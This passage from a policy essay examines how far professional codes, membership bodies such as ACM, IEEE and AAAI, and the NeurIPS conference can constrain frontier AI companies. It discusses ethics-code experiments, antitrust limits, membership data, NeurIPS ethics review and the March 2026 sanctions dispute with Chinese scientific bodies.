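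The company itself would lose very little, even if all its managers belonged to ACM. It could keep selling the model, and no customer or regulator would have to respond to the expulsion. Publicity about the case might embarrass it, but ACM expects everyone involved to keep its proceedings confidential and may treat a breach as a violation of the Code. The colleague would therefore risk a complaint against himself if he told the press about the proceedings. ACM could discipline the manager for punishing him, but its ban on retaliation doesn't bind the company, which could dismiss him.

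### Whether the Code changes what developers do

A code could influence companies without enforcement if developers let it guide their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Only 51 of the professionals had heard of ACM before the study, and 39 of those knew that it had a code of ethics.

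Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM Code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. For each of 11 short scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The scenarios covered topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting a problem. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. The researchers favoured scenarios on which people had disagreed in a pilot study, because a code can't help much with an easy decision.

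The Code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out the two students in the Code group who had neither opened the full Code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

This is weaker evidence against the Code than it sounds. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a useful effect. On the scenario about reporting, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code chose the first option, compared with 33 of the 56 who didn't, a gap of about 12 percentage points. With groups this small, a study can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 27 points or more. The comparison group had also heard that its company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the Code added to that general message. And reading a document once before an online questionnaire differs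 from years of membership in a profession that takes its code seriously.

The one difference the researchers found was that students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been less willing to write the software that cheats the test. None of the 19 who mentioned it had been willing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, noted that the sample behind this finding was very small. The researchers also had no control over who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

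Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Later papers mostly cite it alongside other evidence. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) attributes the problem partly to codes that lack practical guidance. Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and his colleagues cited six studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect.

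The Code's defenders do not claim that reading it will settle hard cases. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, told Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM did not intend it as a comprehensive list of choices and obligations. In a letter printed with the Code, he and Marty Wolf, his co-chair on the ethics committee, described its main function as helping professionals identify the possible effects of their systems. They also wanted it to educate practitioners, encourage them "to resist pressure to act unethically" and tell the public what to expect of them. Murphy-Hill, one of the experimenters, called ACM's effort to keep its code up to date "an admirable thing" in NC State's report of the study (2018).

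The best argument for the Code is that it helps engineers resist pressure, which the experiment didn't test. No manager was pressuring the participants, and they had nothing to lose by giving an ethical answer. At work, an engineer who objects to a release can cite Principle 2.6 and present the objection as a professional duty instead of a personal scruple. This might persuade a manager who respects the Code, or help several engineers object together. It gives an engineer little protection from a manager who doesn't respect the Code, although IEEE has sometimes supported engineers whose employers dismissed them.

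### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt gave a more general reason to doubt codes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many organisations had published AI principles that resembled those of medical ethics. He argued that such principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks, and he identified four differences between the two fields.

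One is a shared aim. Doctors work for the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies, whose directors have traditionally owed such duties to shareholders. This had changed a little by 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI moved its business into one in 2025. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, not users or the public, so Mittelstadt's point largely stands.

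Doctors have also worked out detailed norms over a long history, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common training. AAAI's code gives them a common text, but there is little sign of common habits. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from accredited schools that taught AI ethics in some form, but most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Many of those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled them said they needed the money or couldn't avoid unethical employers, and one was prepared to "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

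The sample was small and voluntary, so it can't represent all computer science students, and the survey didn't examine the ACM Code. Medical students might also rank pay highly. The difference is that a doctor who takes a well-paid job at a bad hospital still answers to a medical regulator.

Mittelstadt's third difference concerns methods. Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and a large body of past cases to help them apply a principle to a particular patient. In 2019, AI developers had hardly any equivalent. Of the differences, this one has changed most since then. ACM publishes case studies with a four-step method for working through them. More importantly, frontier companies now write safety frameworks that set out how they will test their models, and SB 53 requires the large ones to publish theirs. These frameworks could help turn a principle such as 2.5 into something an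 outsider can check, but a professional body has no right to approve or reject them.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise. AI developers faced no comparable professional discipline and little legal risk as individuals. SB 53 has since made large frontier developers liable to civil penalties, but these fall on the company. The individuals who build or approve a frontier model still have no professional licence that could be revoked.

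Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI and focusing more on the ethics of companies than on the ethics of individual professionals. California has so far regulated companies. That is a sensible response to his argument, since companies make the decisions, but it gives ACM and AAAI no new role.

### The limits that antitrust law sets

ACM could try to strengthen its Code by forbidding members to work on certain projects, but US antitrust law would limit what it could forbid. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat a professional body's rules as an agreement among its members.

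The leading case involved NSPE, the society of licensed engineers that campaigned for the software exam. Its code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding, so they could not discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued. NSPE argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and careless work that endangered the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against NSPE without deciding whether this was true. It held that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, so NSPE could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

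The Court still accepted that ethical rules can regulate and even promote competition, and that a code may forbid deception. NSPE could ask the trial court to let it adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. But the courts also barred NSPE from issuing statements that competitive bidding was unethical, so the judgment limited what it could tell its members as well as what it could punish.

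Most of the current ACM Code would probably pass this test. The Code requires honesty about a system's limitations, and it leaves each member to decide whether to accept an assignment. A rule that members must test a model before release is less certain to pass, but ACM could argue that testing benefits competition by improving products and giving customers better information.

A boycott would be much riskier. Suppose that ACM forbade its members to work for any frontier company that refused an independent audit. The rule could give ACM leverage because it would withhold labour the companies need. But its purpose would be to protect the public, and the 1978 decision rules out a defence that relies on public safety alone. In 1986 the Court also ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, although the dentists said they were protecting the quality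 of patients' care.

Employees have more freedom to act together through a union, because US antitrust law exempts much union activity. ACM would struggle to use that exemption because it is not a union and its members include executives, academics and independent consultants. A state legislature could impose the audit requirement itself, since the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not stop states from restricting competition by law.

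## Who joins ACM, IEEE and AAAI, and who goes to NeurIPS instead

ACM's Code does not bind people who never join. The computing bodies have many members, but they appear to attract few people from machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Every frontier model came from that branch. Far more people register for NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, than belong to ACM's group for AI.

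### How many members the bodies have

ACM's members, about 103,000 of them, work on everything from graphics to databases. In *Insights into IEEE Membership*, Choi (2024) fitted trend lines to 17 years of data and found that IEEE membership had grown both worldwide and in the Asia and Pacific region, where he chairs the membership committee.

The IEEE Computer Society's membership is harder to count. The society advertises about 370,000 "community members" and, on its page for new members, *What Do You Want to Accomplish?*, "+50k professionals". Its elections are a better guide, because it publishes both the number of ballots and the turnout. In the 2025 election, IEEE Computer Society (2025) counted 4,457 ballots, a turnout of 13.04 per cent, so about 34,200 people could vote. These voters include professional and graduate student members but not undergraduates. The advertised community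 is therefore more than ten times the size of the voting membership.

The same calculation for earlier years, using the figures in the IEEE Computer Society's 2024 results, gives about 35,300 eligible voters in 2022, 34,600 in 2023 and 34,000 in 2024. Voting membership has therefore hardly changed, although the society's *2025 in Review* reports a 10 per cent rise in total membership in 2025. Both can be true if most of the new members were undergraduates or joined after the voting cut-off on 29 May 2025. *Achievements and Future Directions*, by the society's president and vice-presidents (Washizaki, Aschenbruck and colleagues, 2025), mentions growth among both professionals and students but doesn't give separate figures.

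Student members give a professional body less influence over employers, because many leave the body when they start work. One candidate in an IEEE presidential election said in a statement that about 35 per cent stay on as young professionals.

On 1 July 2025 the IEEE Computer Society had about 26,800 members and affiliates above student grade, and IEEE had recorded the type of employer for 23,700 of them. Of these, 44 per cent (about 10,500 people) worked in industry and 38 per cent in universities. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, whose subjects include neural networks, is closer to machine learning and more academic. Among its members whose type of employer was known, only 26 per cent worked in industry, or about 1,560 people worldwide.

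IEEE's own volunteers see industry as a weak point. In *Region 3 IEEE Industry Engagement*, a presentation for IEEE's region in the south-eastern United States, Kumar (2025) titled one slide "Industry Professionals' Needs – Unmet". Washizaki and colleagues report that the 2025 goals of the Computer Society board responsible for members included more engagement with industry and a higher "perceived value of membership".

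AAAI is much smaller than ACM or IEEE. A figure of about 4,000 members has circulated for years, but its date is unclear, so it is useful only for a rough comparison.

Some bodies also count people who pay nothing as members. The Australian Computer Society (ACS), the local equivalent of BCS, lost 14.7 per cent of its members in its 2024–25 financial year. ACS (2025) attributes most of the fall to a drop in complimentary members after changes to its systems. Those people probably had little to lose from leaving, so they would have given the society almost no leverage even while they were members.

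### ACM's AI group and NeurIPS

ACM has special interest groups for the branches of computing, which its members can choose to join and which are also open to non-members. On 30 June 2024 the AI group, SIGAI, had 1,207 members, according to ACM (2024). All but 30 of them also belonged to ACM, so only about 1% of ACM members had joined.

That December, 19,756 people registered for NeurIPS in Vancouver, up from 1,354 in 2010. Of the 19,756, 16,777 registered to attend in person, and according to NeurIPS (2024), in-person registration would have grown even faster if the organisers had not limited it with a lottery. NeurIPS (2025) gives an approximate total of 26,400 registrations for the next conference, in San Diego and Mexico City, but its separate figures for the two cities and for online registration add up to about 27,300.

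| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ACM's AI group | 1,207 | June 2024 |
| IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, above student grade | 6,502 | July 2025 |
| ICML, another machine learning conference | 9,095 | July 2024 |
| NeurIPS | 19,756 | December 2024 |
| NeurIPS | about 26,400 | December 2025 |

NeurIPS had about 16 times as many registrations in 2024 as SIGAI had members. The ratio exaggerates the difference in commitment, because a person may go to NeurIPS once to present a paper, look for a job or recruit staff, and feel no loyalty to it. SIGAI's total also leaves out ACM members who work on AI but didn't want to pay to join the group, and AAAI suits many AI researchers better than ACM does.

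SIGAI, the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society and AAAI would have about 12,000 members between them, based on the rough figure for AAAI, even if nobody belonged to more than one. That is less than half the number who registered for NeurIPS in 2025, and many of those members work on subjects other than machine learning.

Reviewing is better evidence of commitment than attendance, because it takes many hours and NeurIPS doesn't pay for it. In 2025 the conference had 21,921 technical reviewers, about 18 times the membership of SIGAI, ACM's AI group. Some may have reviewed because NeurIPS expects it of authors, but the conference could still call on far more expert labour than SIGAI could.

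SIGAI had only 150 student members worldwide, counting those who also belonged to ACM, while SIGCHI, the human–computer interaction group, had 1,634. Frontier companies recruit many of their researchers from PhD programmes in machine learning, so a body that doesn't attract those students is unlikely to have them as members later.

SIGCHI had 5,067 members, and SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics group, had 4,836. ACM runs the leading conference in each of these fields, so researchers may join the organisation that runs their conference. But SIGKDD, the data mining group, also runs a leading conference and had only 1,044 members. The Computer Society co-sponsors CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, which received more than 12,000 submissions in 2025. Most researchers who take part in these conferences apparently don't join the bodies that run them.

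### How many work at frontier companies

These totals suggest, but don't directly show, that few of the staff at frontier companies belong to a professional body. The Computer Society's roughly 10,500 industry members work for employers of every kind around the world, while Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. Unless those members are heavily concentrated in a few companies, they can make up only a small share of the staff at any one of them. ACM is larger, but fewer than half of the professional developers in the 2018 experiment on its Code had heard of ACM.

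Frontier companies might have higher membership in ACM, IEEE and AAAI than the rest of the software industry, because they employ many people with doctorates, some of whom will have joined as students or while working at a university. Some senior researchers have also received honours from these bodies. Without better data, nobody can tell how much difference this makes.

ACM and IEEE could estimate how many of their members work at frontier AI companies by matching the employers or work email addresses in their records to a list of those companies and publishing only the totals. IEEE already gives its volunteers access to member data through its OU Analytics tool, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. The matching would miss members who registered with a personal address or haven't updated their details. IEEE doesn't know even the type of employer for 12 per cent of the Computer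 Society's members above student grade.

A survey could avoid some of these problems. NeurIPS could ask registrants where they work and which societies they belong to, although this would leave out engineers who never attend. Researchers could also survey a random sample from the long lists of contributors that some companies publish with their models. About 400 replies would be enough to estimate the share who belong to a society to within roughly five percentage points if the people who replied were typical, but members would probably be more willing to reply.

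The survey should also include a question on whether members would mind being expelled. Only about one in eight of the Computer Society's eligible voters voted in its 2025 election, so many members seem to take little interest in how the society is run. Low turnout is common in large associations, though, and members who don't vote may still value the journals or the honours.

### Why researchers have little reason to join

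Machine learning researchers can publish and read papers without joining a professional body. They usually post their work on free preprint servers, where other researchers can read and cite it before a journal or conference accepts it. ACM traditionally offered its members access to its digital library, but it planned to make all its publications free to read from January 2026. Its page *Why Join ACM?* still lists full-text access among the benefits, along with citation tools, online courses and networking.

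ACM members also pay less to publish. In 2026 an author whose institution has no agreement with ACM pays $250 for a conference paper as a member and $350 as a non-member, according to ACM's *The Blue Diamond* (2025). But about 74 per cent of ACM's journal and conference articles come from institutions that have an agreement, and the extra $100 would be negligible to a frontier company. AAAI members receive a quarterly interactive edition of its magazine, but AAAI also makes the magazine free to everyone.

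ACM has tried to adapt to the way the field publishes. Its publications board's priorities for the 2025 financial year included new AI journals and a scheme for reviewing AI preprints (ACM, 2024). Researchers might value a respected review service, which would give ACM something it could withhold from them. But the service would have to compete with conferences that already provide reviews and a great deal of prestige.

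Careers in machine learning depend heavily on papers at conferences such as NeurIPS. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, about a quarter, so an employer can infer from an accepted paper that reviewers rated the work above most other submissions. Ordinary ACM membership doesn't show this, because nearly anyone working in computing can join by paying the fee. Staff at frontier companies may have even less use for a society, since much of their work is too confidential to publish.

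In its case for joining, ACM doesn't mention any job that requires membership. Legal requirements create steady demand for a professional body's services. The Australian Computer Society, for example, assesses the computing skills of people who need the assessment for certain visas, and it considers uncertainty about migration policy the biggest risk to its income.

Senior academics have more reason to join. ACM and IEEE elect Fellows only from among their members, and the title can help a professor's career. ACM also gives the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, which matters even to people who have never joined. When Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, spoke at NeurIPS in 2025, the organisers mentioned his Turing Award when introducing him. ACM can withhold such honours, but very few people are in line for them, and most of those already have secure careers. An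 engineer in her twenties has no realistic prospect of a Turing Award, so the threat of being denied one is unlikely to affect her decision about whether to work on a risky model.

### The pledge against Nature Machine Intelligence

In 2018 machine learning researchers pledged to boycott a journal without going through a professional body. Springer Nature had announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which would charge for access. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a former president of AAAI, organised an online statement whose signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. More than 3,000 people signed, including staff of Google and other technology companies.

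Some machine learning researchers objected to journals that charged either readers or authors. Their field already had free alternatives, including one that came out of an earlier protest. In 2001 about 40 members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a commercial journal, resigned and backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to both readers and authors. It became one of the field's leading journals.

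ACM and IEEE were badly placed to lead the 2018 protest because both then charged for access to most of their papers. The signatories' objection to charging readers or authors applied to both societies as much as to Springer Nature. ACM's new publishing model would only partly satisfy them, since anyone can now read the papers but some authors have to pay. On charging for papers, at least, many machine learning researchers had firmer views than the societies that claimed to speak for computing.

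The signatories pledged to withhold papers and expert labour from a publisher that needed both. Springer Nature still launched the journal in January 2019, and it has become widely cited. A journal on AI can recruit authors and reviewers from robotics, biology and medicine, where researchers are used to subscription journals. No one could punish signatories who changed their minds. Machine learning researchers have continued to publish mainly at conferences and in free journals, but they would probably have done so anyway.

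The promise was also easy to keep. The signatories could publish elsewhere without any disadvantage, and their employers had no reason to object, since a technology company loses nothing when its researchers avoid one journal. The 2001 resignations were harder because the editors gave up established positions and had to make a new journal work.

A similar pledge against a frontier company would be much harder to organise. Such a company can do without its critics' papers and reviews, but it needs skilled staff. Academics could refuse to work there or collaborate on its research, and they might persuade their students to do the same. The company's own employees could withhold the most, but they would be risking their salaries.

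## What NeurIPS can require of authors and companies

Machine learning careers depend heavily on NeurIPS papers, which gives the conference leverage over researchers. Since 2020 it has attached ethical conditions to acceptance. But a frontier company can release a model without submitting a paper. NeurIPS also depends on its authors and reviewers. When Chinese scientific bodies called a boycott in March 2026, it withdrew a new rule within days.

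### Who runs the conference

The nonprofit foundation that runs NeurIPS exists to "foster the exchange of research advances" in AI and machine learning, according to NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026). Eight of its 15 board members work for companies, as NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) shows. Four work for Google, including its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and the others work for Apple, Microsoft, Meta and the drug company GSK. Nobody on the board works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

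People who register for NeurIPS do not become members of the foundation or elect its board. Running the conference seems to be one way onto the board. The general chairs for 2026, Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University and Razvan Pascanu of Google DeepMind, are on the 2026 board, but neither is listed in NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2025* (2025).

Researchers can volunteer to help organise NeurIPS. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Organizer Nominations*, Lin and Pascanu invited people to nominate themselves or others. The organisers then recruited a senior person for each role, usually someone who had done similar work, and asked that person to help pick a team. The board reviewed the choices before the invitations went out, according to NeurIPS (2026).

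The NeurIPS board sometimes consults attendees. In 2018 it polled past participants on whether to drop the conference's old acronym, NIPS, which many found offensive. It announced in October that it would keep the name, then changed it in November after protests. ACM and IEEE members can at least vote for their leaders, while researchers who dislike a NeurIPS policy can only complain or stay away.

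Most NeurIPS sponsors are companies that want to meet and recruit researchers. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon have sponsored the conference, and so has Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). NeurIPS could turn a sponsor away, and the company would lose a convenient place to recruit.

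But the board is badly placed to use that power to punish a company. Suppose NeurIPS barred OpenAI from exhibiting until it let outsiders audit its models. Employees of Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI for the same researchers, would be among those voting, and OpenAI could argue that its rivals had agreed to shut it out. The Sherman Act's limits on such agreements would then matter as much to NeurIPS as they do to ACM. If the company were Google, four board members would have a conflict of interest. There is no sign that any employer tells board members how to vote, and most of them probably regard the work as a service to their field, but these problems would exist even if all of them were scrupulous.

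### Impact statements and ethics review

NeurIPS has much more power over papers. In 2020 it required every submission to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering the ethical side of the work and its possible effects on society, good and bad. For very theoretical papers, authors could write that the question didn't apply. Reviewers could also recommend rejecting a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science was.

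The conference received just under 9,500 submissions that year. Technical reviewers flagged papers that worried them, and specialists in AI ethics examined those with a good chance of acceptance. The programme chairs, who run the reviewing, reported that they had rejected four papers for ethical reasons and accepted another seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more fully or removing offensive images.

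The four rejections aren't a fair measure of the policy. Papers that were going to fail on technical grounds never reached the ethics specialists, and some authors may have dropped a dubious dataset because they expected questions about it. Nobody can count those cases. The seven conditional acceptances are better evidence that the threat of rejection works, since the authors had to change their papers to be accepted.

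Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues at Northwestern University read a sample of the 2020 statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were, how much uncertainty they expressed and whether they focused on benefits or harms. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers so that others could compare them by subject and type of institution. Because both projects examined the text of the statements, neither could show whether writing one had led anybody to do different research, which is what a company would notice.

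In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors answer questions about their claims, data, computing resources, treatment of human participants and possible harms to society. They can answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and an honest "no" is not by itself grounds for rejection. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist. Under the 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), authors need not write a separate section on broader impacts, but they should still consider the harm their work might do.

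The handbook also contains a code of ethics, which is more specific than ACM's in places. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits work that facilitates illegal activity. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, for example by requiring users to agree to a code of conduct.

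NeurIPS can investigate a breach at any time, even after the conference. It can withdraw the paper, restrict the authors' participation in future years, pass their names to related conferences and inform their employers. A researcher would fear these penalties more than expulsion from ACM, because they affect publications that employers look at.

The conditions apply only to the research in the paper, however, not to everything the authors' employer does. The rule on safeguards covers a model that authors release with their work, so a company could submit a paper about a new training method, leave out the model that uses it, and still comply fully with the code. NeurIPS also requires anonymous submissions, which protects unknown researchers from bias but prevents reviewers from examining a frontier company's paper more strictly on the grounds that its work is riskier.

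NeurIPS asks how much computing power went into each paper, which would interest a regulator. But some of the answers are optional, and reviewers do not use them.

### What a company loses by not publishing

Authors lose little that they cannot recover when NeurIPS rejects their paper. They can post it online the same day and send it to another conference. Rejection carries no disgrace either, because most submissions fail and luck can decide the outcome. In 2021 the organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. A company could easily blame a rejection on an unlucky choice of reviewers.

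A company that never submits the work loses even less, and companies are least likely to submit their most valuable research. In 2017 Google researchers presented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, at NeurIPS, where competitors could read about it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, and customers bought the model without those details.

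Google has become more careful about publishing too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One of the current and former staff it interviewed could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. That October, The Information reported that Meta had added another layer of review before researchers at its AI laboratory could publish. These accounts came mostly from people inside the companies, who may have had grievances, but the change they describe makes commercial sense.

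Counts of papers are harder to interpret. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, which maps the AI industry, showing that Tsinghua University overtook Google in 2025 as the largest contributor of papers to NeurIPS. This could have happened without Google publishing any less. The totals also don't show which papers a company held back, so Google could publish as many as ever while withholding its best ideas.

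The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall. A company with a low score can still have many papers at NeurIPS, so publication there is a poor guide to openness about products.

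Chinese companies publish a great deal. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together had 447 of the 5,356 papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The figures come from an analysis by the researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy, reported by the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 in *AI研究格局巨變*. Conference rules would presumably matter more to them than to OpenAI, although these companies could become more secretive too.

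DeepSeek, another Chinese company, agreed to peer review of a paper on its R1 model, which the journal Nature published in September 2025. After reviewers asked for changes, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety. This is more than NeurIPS has obtained from most frontier companies about a flagship model. But DeepSeek had already released R1 in January, so the reviewers could improve the public record but could not delay the release.

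A conference has some leverage over companies because their researchers want to publish. Researchers who can't publish find it harder to move to another job or return to a university, and some will choose an employer that lets them. This probably explains why companies still submit so many papers, but allowing some publishing is a much smaller concession than changing how they build or release a model.

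### The sanctions rule of March 2026

In 2026 NeurIPS tried to exclude authors because of their employers, though it later called this a mistake. In the handbook for that year's conference, released on 23 March, NeurIPS explained that because its foundation is in California, it had to obey US sanctions and could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had never before tied submissions to sanctions so explicitly.

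The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business. It also keeps lists with narrower effects. One names Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, whose shares Americans may not buy but whose papers they can lawfully review. The trouble arose mainly because the handbook linked to a tool that searched all of OFAC's lists together, so readers concluded that NeurIPS would refuse papers from Huawei and many other Chinese organisations.

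Accounts of the original wording differ. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a clause that mentions only SDNs and closely matches the current one. NeurIPS has acknowledged changing the link and clarifying the text. Whatever the original wording was, the link made the rule look far broader than the law.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional body for computing, responded on 25 March. It accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. CCF said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the rule wasn't corrected. Many Chinese universities use that list to judge researchers' work, so removal could make NeurIPS papers count for less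 in promotions.

The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day and planned to take NeurIPS off its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics also objected. Some researchers elsewhere joined in, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore. She announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year because the policy "unfairly harms researchers", according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

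On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official federation of the country's scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would instead spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. Applicants for CAST projects could also no longer list papers from that year's NeurIPS among their main achievements, according to CAST's *Statement* (2026). Chinese societies could still assess the papers and give authors credit for them.

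NeurIPS apologised later the same day. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go further than the law required. Baptista reported for Reuters that the restriction now covered only the SDN list, as in earlier years. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference will consider papers from organisations on OFAC's other lists. The corrected page still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. This error supports the foundation's account that the rule came from carelessness.

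CAST kept its policy after the apology, according to The Wire China. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair at NeurIPS, overseeing the review of a group of papers, told the publication that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that others would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would damage their careers. Other researchers were still undecided a few weeks before the deadline. Lijun Wu, a member of the 2026 organising committee, wrote on a Chinese social network that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive.

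### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

CCF had already had a similar dispute with IEEE. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The US-based IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, because reviewers might see technical information covered by the restrictions. Huawei staff could still be IEEE members, attend conferences and submit papers.

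The instruction became public at the end of May, and Chinese researchers reacted angrily. Haixia Zhang, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of IEEE journals. CCF suspended its cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society and asked its members not to submit papers to that society or review for it. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June. It said that the Commerce Department had clarified the rules and that IEEE had wanted only to protect its volunteers from legal risk.

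IEEE and NeurIPS both read an American law too broadly, then retreated when it turned out not to require their restrictions. IEEE had barred Huawei's staff from unpaid work for its journals, while NeurIPS had appeared to bar the company's researchers from publishing there. Huawei could have tolerated either restriction, because it kept its engineers, products and customers, and its researchers could have sent their papers elsewhere. The restriction on reviewers may have hurt IEEE more than Huawei, because IEEE had to find other people to do the work.

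An earlier IEEE case suggests that a society can sometimes do better by arguing with the government. OFAC had ruled that journals needed its permission to edit papers by authors in countries under a US embargo. According to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed the ruling in 2004, which let IEEE's journals go on reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Cuba and other embargoed countries. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, wanted NeurIPS to say whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions in 2026. NeurIPS had little to lose by asking, and none of the Chinese bodies could have asked on its behalf.

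### Why the boycott moved a conference

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for people who work in AI, uses the phrase "Why China Had Leverage" in its title for the episode, and there is a good case for that view. China overtook the United States in NeurIPS papers in 2025, according to the same AI World analysis. At ICLR in 2026, researchers in mainland China wrote 43.7 per cent of accepted papers, against 31.9 per cent for the United States. Authors also do much of the reviewing at these conferences, and NeurIPS would have struggled to replace its Chinese reviewers before the next round.

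The threat was also more credible than the pledge against Nature Machine Intelligence, which relied on signatories keeping a promise. Universities used CCF's list in promotion decisions and CAST had grants to give, so a Chinese researcher who ignored the boycott by submitting a paper had something to lose. ACM has nothing like this, since American universities don't promote people according to a list it controls.

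The boycott may have worked, since the reversal came two days after CCF's statement and within hours of CAST's. But we can't tell from the timing what NeurIPS would have done without it. Somebody would surely have pointed out the error, and the foundation could correct it without breaking the law, which had never required the wider ban. CCF also wanted NeurIPS to restore equal rights for all institutions, but the conference still refuses papers from anyone affiliated with an SDN. If US law had covered Huawei's papers, NeurIPS would have had to choose between losing its Chinese authors and risking prosecution, and the boycott would probably have failed.

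CCF's list may also have less influence than universities' use of it suggests. CCF had downgraded another AI conference, IJCAI, yet Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to it in 2026, and they submitted more than researchers from any other country, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. But a downgrade is milder than removal from the list, and IJCAI had not offended anyone in the way that NeurIPS had.

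Other Western organisations are just as exposed to a Chinese boycott. Scott Delman of ACM told The Wire China that authors based in China were responsible for 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles ACM published in 2025, double the level of 2020. CCF could therefore put considerable pressure on ACM as well. It couldn't use the same method on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company needs Chinese researchers to review its work or submit papers to it, and removing a conference from CCF's list would hardly affect either company.

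American researchers could try to copy the boycott by persuading NeurIPS to refuse papers from any company that released a dangerous model. The company's researchers would then lose a place to publish, as Huawei's researchers seemed about to in March 2026. But the company could pay them more, or let them publish on its own website, and keep selling the model.

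## Engineers against their employers: BART in 1972 and OpenAI in 2024

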